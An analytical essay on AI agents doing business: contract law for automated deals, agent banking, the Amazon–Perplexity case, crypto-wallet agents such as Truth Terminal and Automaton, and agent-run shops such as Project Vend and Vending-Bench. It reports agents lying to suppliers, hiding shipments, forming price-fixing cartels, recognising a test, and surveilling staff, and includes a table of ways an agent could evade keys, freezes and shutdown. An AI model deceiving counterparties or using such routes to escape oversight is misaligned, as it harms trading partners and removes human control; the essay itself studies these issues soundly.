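The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has tried to fill the gap with a model law, which countries can choose whether to enact. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution behind it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote on 4 December 2024. According to the official guide in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the law covers AI systems with unpredictable output. The parties can agree in advance whose act each output is. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms on automated contracting for businesses in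 *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. If the parties have agreed nothing, the output counts as the act of the person who used the system to produce it.

The guide explains this as the person most closely linked to the action. A judge might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is normal in the trade. The person does not need to know about each deal, and cannot disown one just because it was unexpected.

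An optional article softens that last rule. The other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Quoine's borrowers could have made a good argument under this article. But the text does not specify when the other side must have known, and the Singapore judges disagreed on that point.

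Under all these rules, a contract can be binding even if nobody read it, and the rights and debts under it belong to the person behind the software. If a design firm tells its agent to spend at most 500 dollars on printing and the agent orders 5,000 dollars' worth of brochures, the firm will probably own the brochures and owe the printer 5,000 dollars. The firm might not have to pay if the printer knew about the limit. Otherwise it can only complain to whoever supplied the agent.

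### When there is nobody behind the software

An agent might hire a freelance illustrator for 2,000 dollars and not pay her after she delivers the drawings. If the agent has an operator who is hiding, she has a contract with him, but she has to find him. Whoever later collects the agent's profits would be a good candidate, since benefit is one of the factors in the UNCITRAL guide.

The case is harder if the agent's operator was a company that no longer exists and nobody else controls or profits from the agent. The illustrator is then the only person in the deal. The Uniform Act requires two, the E-SIGN Act requires someone who can be bound, and UNCITRAL's factors do not clearly identify anyone. She might bring a claim against the firm that rents out the server or the developer of the underlying model, because both earned fees. But she would probably fail, because the guide distinguishes a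 business that offers a system as a service from the person who uses it to make a contract.

Neither she nor the agent would then have a contract to enforce. If it had paid her in advance and she had drawn nothing, nobody could sue for a refund. She would probably keep the copyright in any drawings she delivered, because there would be nobody to transfer it to.

An ownerless agent could do business where both sides perform at the same time, for example by paying for computing time minute by minute. It would struggle with anything that depends on an enforceable promise, such as a loan, a lease, an insurance policy or an invoice payable in 30 days. Ordinary businesses grow largely through such promises, so the lack of contract rights might limit the agent's wealth more than the lack of copyright. The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems contract rights of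 their own.

### Opening a bank account

A bank account is also a contract, and the balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. An agent cannot be owed a debt, but identity checks would normally prevent it from opening an account before that issue arose.

Before an American bank opens an account for a person, it must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must then verify their identity, often with a passport or driving licence. A company must supply a tax number and usually its registration documents, and the bank must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, along with one person who manages it. British and European banks make similar checks. Governments introduced these rules to catch money launderers and people under sanctions, but an AI agent cannot meet them because it has no date of birth or passport and is not a registered company.

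An AI agent could get past a bank's identity checks with forged documents or a stolen identity, or by persuading a person to open the account, as criminals already do. The account would be in a false name or someone else's, and the bank could freeze it if it found out. The agent could open a cryptocurrency wallet without these checks.

The checks identify the customer but don't establish who or what operates the account afterwards. A customer can let an agent use a browser that is already logged in, give the agent a card number with a spending limit, or authorise it through a service that connects to the bank.

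Consumer agents now work this way on a large scale. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. They can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA (October 2026) in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

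If one of these agents buys a kettle for 60 dollars on its user's card and resells it for 80, the 20-dollar profit belongs to the user. If it buys ten kettles by mistake, the user will probably have to pay for them. American rules limit a customer's losses when a stranger makes payments from the customer's bank account, but generally not when the customer gave that person access to the account. How that rule applies to software is unsettled. If the user dies, the agent might keep buying things until the bank learns of the death, but it would be spending the estate's money.

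### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Shops may object even when the customer and the bank do not. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. The Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

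According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures, with its users' permission, kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stay away. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

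On 4 August the court cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) focused on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. The judges held that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". They added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity break in.

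*Delegation Rights* had treated as open the question of whether account holders may insist on using an agent when a platform objects, and this ruling resolves only part of it. Smith limited the ruling to two anti-hacking laws and the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways. The outcome might well be different for an agent that logs in from its developer's servers instead of the user's computer.

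Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Perplexity therefore remained free of the injunction, but the lawsuit was still undecided.

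Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar this kind of traffic, which slightly overstates a preliminary ruling on two statutes. The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It could therefore forbid customers to use agents and close the accounts of those who do, but this would punish its own customers in order to stop Perplexity.

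## Truth Terminal and Automaton: agents with cryptocurrency wallets

Amazon or a bank can keep an AI agent out by closing the customer's account, but a cryptocurrency wallet has no such account to close. When someone sets up a wallet, the software picks a very large random number, the secret key, and uses it to calculate an address to which anyone can send coins. To spend the coins, the software uses the key to sign an instruction such as "send 20 dollars' worth to this address". The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and then record the payment. They do not check who signed, so an agent that would fail a bank's identity checks can use a wallet as easily as anyone else.

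Two people with copies of the same key can each spend the whole balance, and whoever acts first gets the money. An agent therefore has exclusive control of a wallet only if nobody else has the key. If every copy of the key is lost, the coins stay at the address permanently.

### The chatbot with 43 million dollars

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes, memes and musings on X. Burt Helm of The Information describes its creator, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models. Ayrey released the bot in June 2024. It had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it that summer.

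Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for its own processor, plus $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. CoinGape reported that he later described the money as an unconditional personal research grant and said he had nothing to do with the token that followed.

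That token was Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a meme coin, which is a cryptocurrency with no business behind it and a price that depends on attention. Crypto traders created and promoted it in response to the bot's posts, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, and the bot's share was soon worth over a million dollars. The total value of all GOAT peaked at 1 billion dollars in December 2024, according to Hu, Liu and Rong's *Trustless Autonomy* (2025).

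Other people then sent the bot their own new tokens, hoping that a mention from it would raise the price. One of these, SCOOP, was based on an idea in the bot's writings. The wallet's SCOOP tokens were worth over 7 million dollars one morning and 4.4 million later the same day, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. By early 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of meme coin with a paper value of 43 million dollars, CryptoRank reported, but selling them quickly would have made most of their prices collapse. That total is nearly two years old, and the coins are so volatile that it is a poor guide to their current value.

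Truth Terminal could not spend any of its cryptocurrency itself. CoinGape reported that the bot was fully capable of making its own trades, and Hu and colleagues also describe it as managing its own wallet. But Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, and Blockworks described the power to sign transactions as something the bot might get in the future. Ayrey promised to leave the holdings alone until he had a transparent way of governing them. He also had 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, worth half a million dollars at the price of 40 cents that CoinGape gave for 18 October 2024. He said he had not traded since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked.

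It was harder to say who owned the coins than who controlled them. Under a presumption like Scotland's, Ayrey would have owned them unless someone showed otherwise, because he could transfer them. Ayrey said he was only looking after them for the bot. He compared the bot to a bored teenage boy who blows up letterboxes, and considered a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the assets and guide the bot.

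ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey announced a foundation in January 2025 to manage the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. A foundation can normally own property, but Ayrey described it as managing the assets, so there is some doubt about whether ownership was also transferred. He and a finance committee also discussed what to do with the coins. The wallet's holding of another meme coin, Fartcoin, was sold to private buyers on condition that they "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. A private sale also avoids dumping coins on the open market. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and said he ultimately wanted the bot to become an autonomous entity.

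### What the bot did and what people did

According to Ayrey, Truth Terminal wrote all of its posts itself, including the request for money. People took the other steps: Andreessen sent the bitcoin, a stranger minted GOAT, traders pushed up the price, hundreds of token promoters sent tokens to the wallet, and Ayrey kept the key to it.

At the time, some commentators said that people worried about AI had warned of this scenario, in which a persuasive model gets humans to give it resources. The newsletter amistrongeryet replied that the story was less interesting than it looked and was mainly about crypto. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar called the episode partly a pump-and-dump scheme but also a harbinger of how weird an economy of AI agents would be.

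The sceptical reading fits the transfers better. Most of the senders wanted to profit from the bot's audience, and they would probably have sent tokens to a human comedian with the same reach. Andreessen's gift is stronger evidence for the other side, because he paid in real bitcoin after the bot had named a sum and given reasons. But he knew he was talking to a bot, and he was funding an art and research project that involved a human.

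### Hiding the key from its makers

An outsider could not tell whether Ayrey was writing the bot's posts or following its wishes. In 2024, Nous Research and developers from the crypto research group Flashbots tried to remove that doubt. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes their bot, TEE_HEE, which ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot see inside.

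The program created its Ethereum key inside the sealed area and never sent it out. Taking over an X account was harder, because a person who has seen a password cannot prove that they forgot it. The program first changed the password of an email account that had no recovery options. It then logged in to X, set a new password, moved the account to that email address, deleted any linked phone number or app, and ended every other session. Finally, the chip issued a signed certificate containing the account's name and a fingerprint of the running software. Anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code and see that no person had the login.

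TEE_HEE's makers kept two ways to step in. The system printed the X login details for them after seven days, and they could unplug the single machine the bot ran on. The bot also depended on an outside company, OpenRouter, for the language model that wrote its text. The certificate was good evidence that nobody else could use the key, but the bot would stop posting if OpenRouter closed the account.

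Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on such agents and asked why anyone would want them. The main reason they gave was trust, because buyers of an agent's token worry that its developer will sell everything and disappear. One developer explained that when the agent holds the key, "it won't be dumped". Another said that his team's agent ran entirely in sealed hardware and that even its developer could not get into its email. He also described a system in which one key holder, several together, or the members of a DAO (a group that runs its rules and funds through programs on a blockchain) approve changes to the agent. These people could presumably also approve a change that sends the agent's money elsewhere.

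Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs a population of agents on such hardware. Each agent begins by issuing its own token, pays its costs from the proceeds if people buy the token, and can produce successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites an earlier study that recorded some agents surviving and others going extinct. Income from selling a meme coin depends on speculators continuing to buy it, and stops if the trading site changes its rules.

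### Automaton

In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen released Conway Research's *Automaton*, free software for running an agent that has to pay for its own computing and stops when it runs out of money.

On its first start, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that rents out servers and access to language models. The person who starts it supplies a name, an address of their own and a first instruction. The agent then repeatedly reviews its balance and history, decides on an action, carries it out and checks the result. It can run code, register web domains, publish websites and rewrite its own program while running.

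The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. It makes these payments through x402, a standard backed by Coinbase, the large American crypto exchange. The standard is named after 402, an old web error code that means "payment required" and had hardly been used. A website answers the agent's request with the code and a price, the wallet signs a payment, and the site delivers the page or service. Nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase.

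As the balance falls, the agent moves to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. Near zero, it uses as little computing as it can while "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. A successful agent can start a copy of itself by renting another server, putting money in a new wallet and writing a first instruction. The copy must then earn enough to cover its own running costs.

Every automaton also has three written laws, which it passes on to its copies. The first forbids harm, fraud and theft, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires honest work, and the third forbids deception. The program prevents agents from editing these laws, and an agent's creator may audit every change it makes to itself. However, the software is open source, so anyone can delete the laws before starting an agent. The laws also conflict with the instruction to look for any path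 to revenue. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect that an agent optimising for income may find spam or fraud more profitable than legal work, and that alignment training reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to such agents in general. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports his view that they "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" and that Ethereum should be supplying guardrails instead. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen replies that people will build these agents anyway and that it is safer to do it in the open. That is a reasonable argument for publishing an experiment, but a weaker one for giving the same software to thousands of strangers.

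### Earnings and costs

Qu and colleagues give a simple test of whether an agent supports itself. Its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(retries)

The last item is the money that goes on failed attempts. Suppose an agent earns 20 dollars a day and spends 9 on its model, 3 on tools, 4 on a server, 1 on fees and 5 on retries. It loses 2 dollars a day, so 60 dollars in its wallet will last a month. (These amounts are invented.)

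Wen has not published the figures needed to apply this test to Automaton. He said in February that thousands of automatons were running, but also that he was loading server credits 1,000 dollars at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. His credit was then keeping at least some of them running. He would not say which agents were making money because, he said, traders do not reveal what works. But he could publish the agents' total income without revealing any strategy, and the payments are on a public blockchain anyway.

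An agent called sami is better documented and seems to come from a Japanese research project. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents long-term memory, internet access, a means of payment and a budget that worked as a kind of metabolism. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a popular version of the story, taken from a single thread on X. In that version, researchers gave six agents 600 dollars each and left them unattended. Five ran out of money, and sami survived by looking for paid coding tasks and selling books.

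The agent's own blog, however, indicates that it did not support itself. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, sami explains that someone else chose and provided its daily $15, which had come to $870 after 58 days. According to the title of a later entry, *79 Days, $2370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent had earned about two cents for every dollar it spent. If it really started with $600, somebody must have added at least $1,720 by then. The two entries are hard to reconcile, because spending would have had to jump to about $70 a day in the three weeks between them, unless the second includes costs that the first left out. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from an AI agent's account of its own finances, though an agent that wanted to look self-supporting would be unlikely to invent them.

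Trading has produced the largest body of evidence. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' real cryptocurrency in a market of 12 meme coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each agent called its model about 100 times a day. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group could predict whether prices would rise or fall. The second group lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

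A few reports are more positive. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, though that figure comes from its maker's LinkedIn post and excludes costs. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped running on a platform where a deposit funds each agent. Users shut some of them down, and others stopped when their deposits ran out. Shortly before it stopped, one agent had added a subscription form to its website and left a note about its plans for the mailing list.

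None of this is good evidence that an agent has supported itself for long from its own wallet. Models have improved a lot since early 2026 and computing keeps getting cheaper, so the losses may not last. An agent could also break even by doing one narrow kind of work that earns slightly more than it costs.

### Wallets from Coinbase and other large firms

Most people who want an agent to handle cryptocurrency do not want it to be independent. In February 2026 Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". The crypto critic Molly White responded with a mock instruction telling every such agent to transfer all its assets to her. Her joke was based on prompt injection, a real attack in which an agent reads text that someone has planted and obeys it as if the agent's user had written it. A victim who loses cryptocurrency this way has no bank to reverse the payment.

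In June, Coinbase began letting customers connect agents to their accounts to trade and make payments, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). In November, Base, the blockchain network that Coinbase started, added a way for agents to receive, transfer and spend funds, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*.

Companies can also keep the key from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a signing service that holds keys in the same kind of sealed hardware that TEE_HEE used to keep its key from the humans. The agent asks the service to sign a payment, and the service checks the request against rules the customer has set, such as a limit of 50 dollars a day or a list of approved recipients. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send away 10,000 dollars, the service does not sign the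 payment. The customer has title to the money and, through the rules, most of the control over it.

### How independent these agents are

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets software make payments without a person approving each one, which the survey calls automation. It does not make the software more intelligent or prevent an operator from switching off the server.

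Qu and colleagues describe four levels of agent independence. An agent at the first level uses a sponsor's accounts and money. At the second, it controls its own funds and covers its costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can start copies of itself faster than people shut them down, and at the fourth, it can also adapt its methods when platforms change their defences. Truth Terminal stayed at the first level regardless of its wallet's value, because Ayrey controlled the money. Sami was also still at the first level after 79 days. Automaton contains the machinery for all four levels, but without evidence that its agents cover their costs, placing them even at the second is hard to justify.

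Developers may not want their agents to become fully independent. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which every copy of an agent shares one wallet with the developer, who can stop the copies from spreading by withdrawing the money. In another, each copy has a private wallet and pays its developer part of any surplus as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect these profitable arrangements to appear before fully independent ones. A developer who collects the tax would also be an obvious person for a creditor to sue.

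### Where people can still step in

An agent with a full wallet depends on several businesses, and each gives people a way to intervene.

| Who can act | What they can do | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a copy of the key | Move the money | Keep the only key in sealed hardware |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze coins at an address | Hold bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer |
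| Exchange or trading site | Refuse to convert coins, or delist a token | Deal directly with people who accept crypto |
| Model provider | Close the agent's account | Run a model that anyone can download |
| Server host | Switch off the machine | Keep copies with other hosts |
| Seller | Turn away automated customers | Pay a person to make the purchase |

The stablecoin issuer is probably the most useful of these for a court. The large issuers can freeze the coins at an address by blocklisting it, even if nobody knows where the agent is running or who started it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* predicts that control of ownerless agents will depend largely on measures like this, because nobody can delete a program from a blockchain. In 2016, undoing the damage from a failed program at an investment fund called The DAO required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

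*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reported in October that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could pay in cryptocurrency.

An agent can get around any one of these obstacles, but doing so usually makes it poorer or less capable. An agent that replaces a commercial model with a downloadable one must rent powerful processors to run it, which costs money and adds another host. Sealed hardware relies on the chipmaker, whose signature makes the certificate believable. Switching from stablecoins to ether exposes the agent's savings to price swings. An agent like sami, with 50 dollars of income, could not afford any of these workarounds.

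Qu and colleagues answer that central control can make self-sustaining agents rare but cannot rule them out. If hosts shut down five copies of an agent a day and it starts six, some copies will keep running. The arithmetic is right, but each new copy costs money, so the agent needs a substantial profit as well as a supply of careless hosts. An agent run by a thief, or one that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines without being told to, might get the money more easily than an honest one.

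They also propose that the law attach duties to the agent's funds, which authorities could freeze or seize, and that people who help deploy the agent or profit from it remain liable. Freezing the funds doesn't require the key, but seizing them usually does, unless the issuer is willing to cancel the frozen coins and issue new ones to somebody else. If an agent owes an illustrator 2,000 dollars and holds it in ether, with the only key inside a sealed chip, a court can have the machine unplugged. The ether will still be visible at its address on the public record, but nobody will be able to transfer it to her.

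## Project Vend and other businesses run by AI agents

Sami, the agent that blogged about its own finances, had a daily allowance and an internet connection, and earned about $50 in 79 days. Since 2025, companies have told other agents to make a profit and given them much more to work with, including inventory, premises, human helpers and, in one case, $100,000.

### The fridge in the lunchroom

In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions told it that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part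 of these instructions but leaves the starting balance blank.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products and talked to customers on Slack, the office chat system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, and Claudius's instructions listed an hourly charge for it. Claudius's email tool could not reach the outside world. When Claudius wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs replied in their place without telling it, so Claudius never had to persuade a real supplier to do business with an AI agent.

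The shop lost money. Anthropic showed the loss on a chart without stating a total, and traced the steepest drop to a large purchase of tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one of the cubes, a heavy novelty item, as a joke. Others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

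Claudius was also easy to talk into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discount codes again. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this.

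### Checklists and a chief executive

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. It also had more machines, including one in New York and one in London. Weeks of selling goods at a loss largely disappeared.

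One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before it answered a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of badgering it for deals, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a shop with new customers.

Anthropic also made an agent called Seymour Cash chief executive, to manage Claudius. In one message Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and put the quarter's total at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but understated the remaining gap by about $64. Discounts fell by about 80% under Cash. But it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have started to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had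 many of the same blind spots. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise did better. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver for them.

Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. People also intervened in other deals. Cash and Claudius were ready to fix a price of 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius could not answer for either promise, so the companies behind the shop would probably have had to if nobody had intervened.

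Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

These shops were tiny even without hostile customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales at just over $14,000 for the seven machines the company had installed in offices by then, or about $2,000 a machine before subtracting the cost of the goods.

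### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated shop, where results are easier to compare. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model finds suppliers online and haggles with them by email. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

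When the test came out in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. A year later the best score had tripled to $16,484, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 新智元. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this was calculated and not measured from people playing the game.

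Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, finished only twelfth, with $9,628. It identified the situation as a test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. Its orders were too small for wholesale prices and it haggled weakly, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the poor result. I expect the same model would behave differently if it treated its customers as real, so its score is weak evidence of how well or badly it would do in real trade.

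### Lies and cartels

Some of the simulated profits came from dishonesty. According to its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely" on its bank balance, which gives it little reason to treat suppliers or customers fairly.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives examples of how the models did business, taken from their emails and notes. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The rival matched the false price, which would save $350 on 1,000 cans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Models often misstate prices by mistake, so Andon Labs counted a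 false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

In another version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

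A lie could clearly help a model in a single negotiation, but it is less clear that dishonest models earned more over a year. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it outscored every other model in that comparison. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and made less money than Opus 5. The models also differ in business skill, so measuring how much the misconduct added would require runs of the same model with and without it.

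If the shops were real, suppliers could sue the operator over the unpaid goods, and a cartel would expose the operators to antitrust claims. An operator who sees only a rising bank balance might not learn about the unpaid goods or the cartel until a claim arrived.

### Luna's boutique

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The company's founders signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna stocked the shop with candles, books, art prints and games. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

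The founders were right. By September only $60,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The store was losing about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the rest of the money would run out in seven or eight months, with about two years left on the lease. But opening costs presumably account for part of the $40,000 loss, so the regular monthly loss may be smaller.

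SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. Although a human clerk was standing at the counter, he had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna to buy an Olipop root beer. Luna told him that the shop did not sell lollipops.

Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. But Felix Carson, a shop clerk, told IEEE Spectrum he almost felt that he ran the shop himself, alongside Luna, an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he did not want to leave the floor unattended. He also called it a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off.

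Luna had enough power over its staff to dismiss one of them, as Barmann (2026) reported in August in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. SFGate reported that the employee had been late, left the shop during a shift and charged snacks to the store's card. An OECD incident summary, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), also lists false statements by Luna, surveillance of employees and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

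Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where it signed the lease and put an agent called Mona in charge, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, puts the café's sales at 44,000 kronor, or about $5,000. That figure doesn't subtract rent, wages or ingredients. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with email, phone and banking tools.

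### 186 deals between colleagues

Agents had an easier job in Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic held for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then negotiated for them on Slack and made deals without prior approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees met and exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this.

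Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

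The agents themselves gained nothing from the trades. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did. If this holds in larger markets, people who can afford better agents could gain about an eighth of the price on each trade at the expense of people who do not notice the loss.

### An account for one machine

GPT-6 Sol's result in Vending-Bench 2 gives a rough idea of what an agent might earn from a real vending machine. The model ended the simulated year with $14,428 on average, and Andon Labs put the computing cost at $104. In the simulation, the model restocks with a software command, so a real machine would also need a paid helper. The account below assumes five hours of help a week at $30 an hour.

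| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30,000 | Invented |
| Goods and refunds | −$15,342 | Chosen to fit the final balance |
| Machine fee | −$730 | $2 a day |
| **Gain in the bank balance** | **$13,928** | Final balance less the $500 start |
| Computing | −$104 | Andon Labs |
| Human labour | −$7,800 | Invented |
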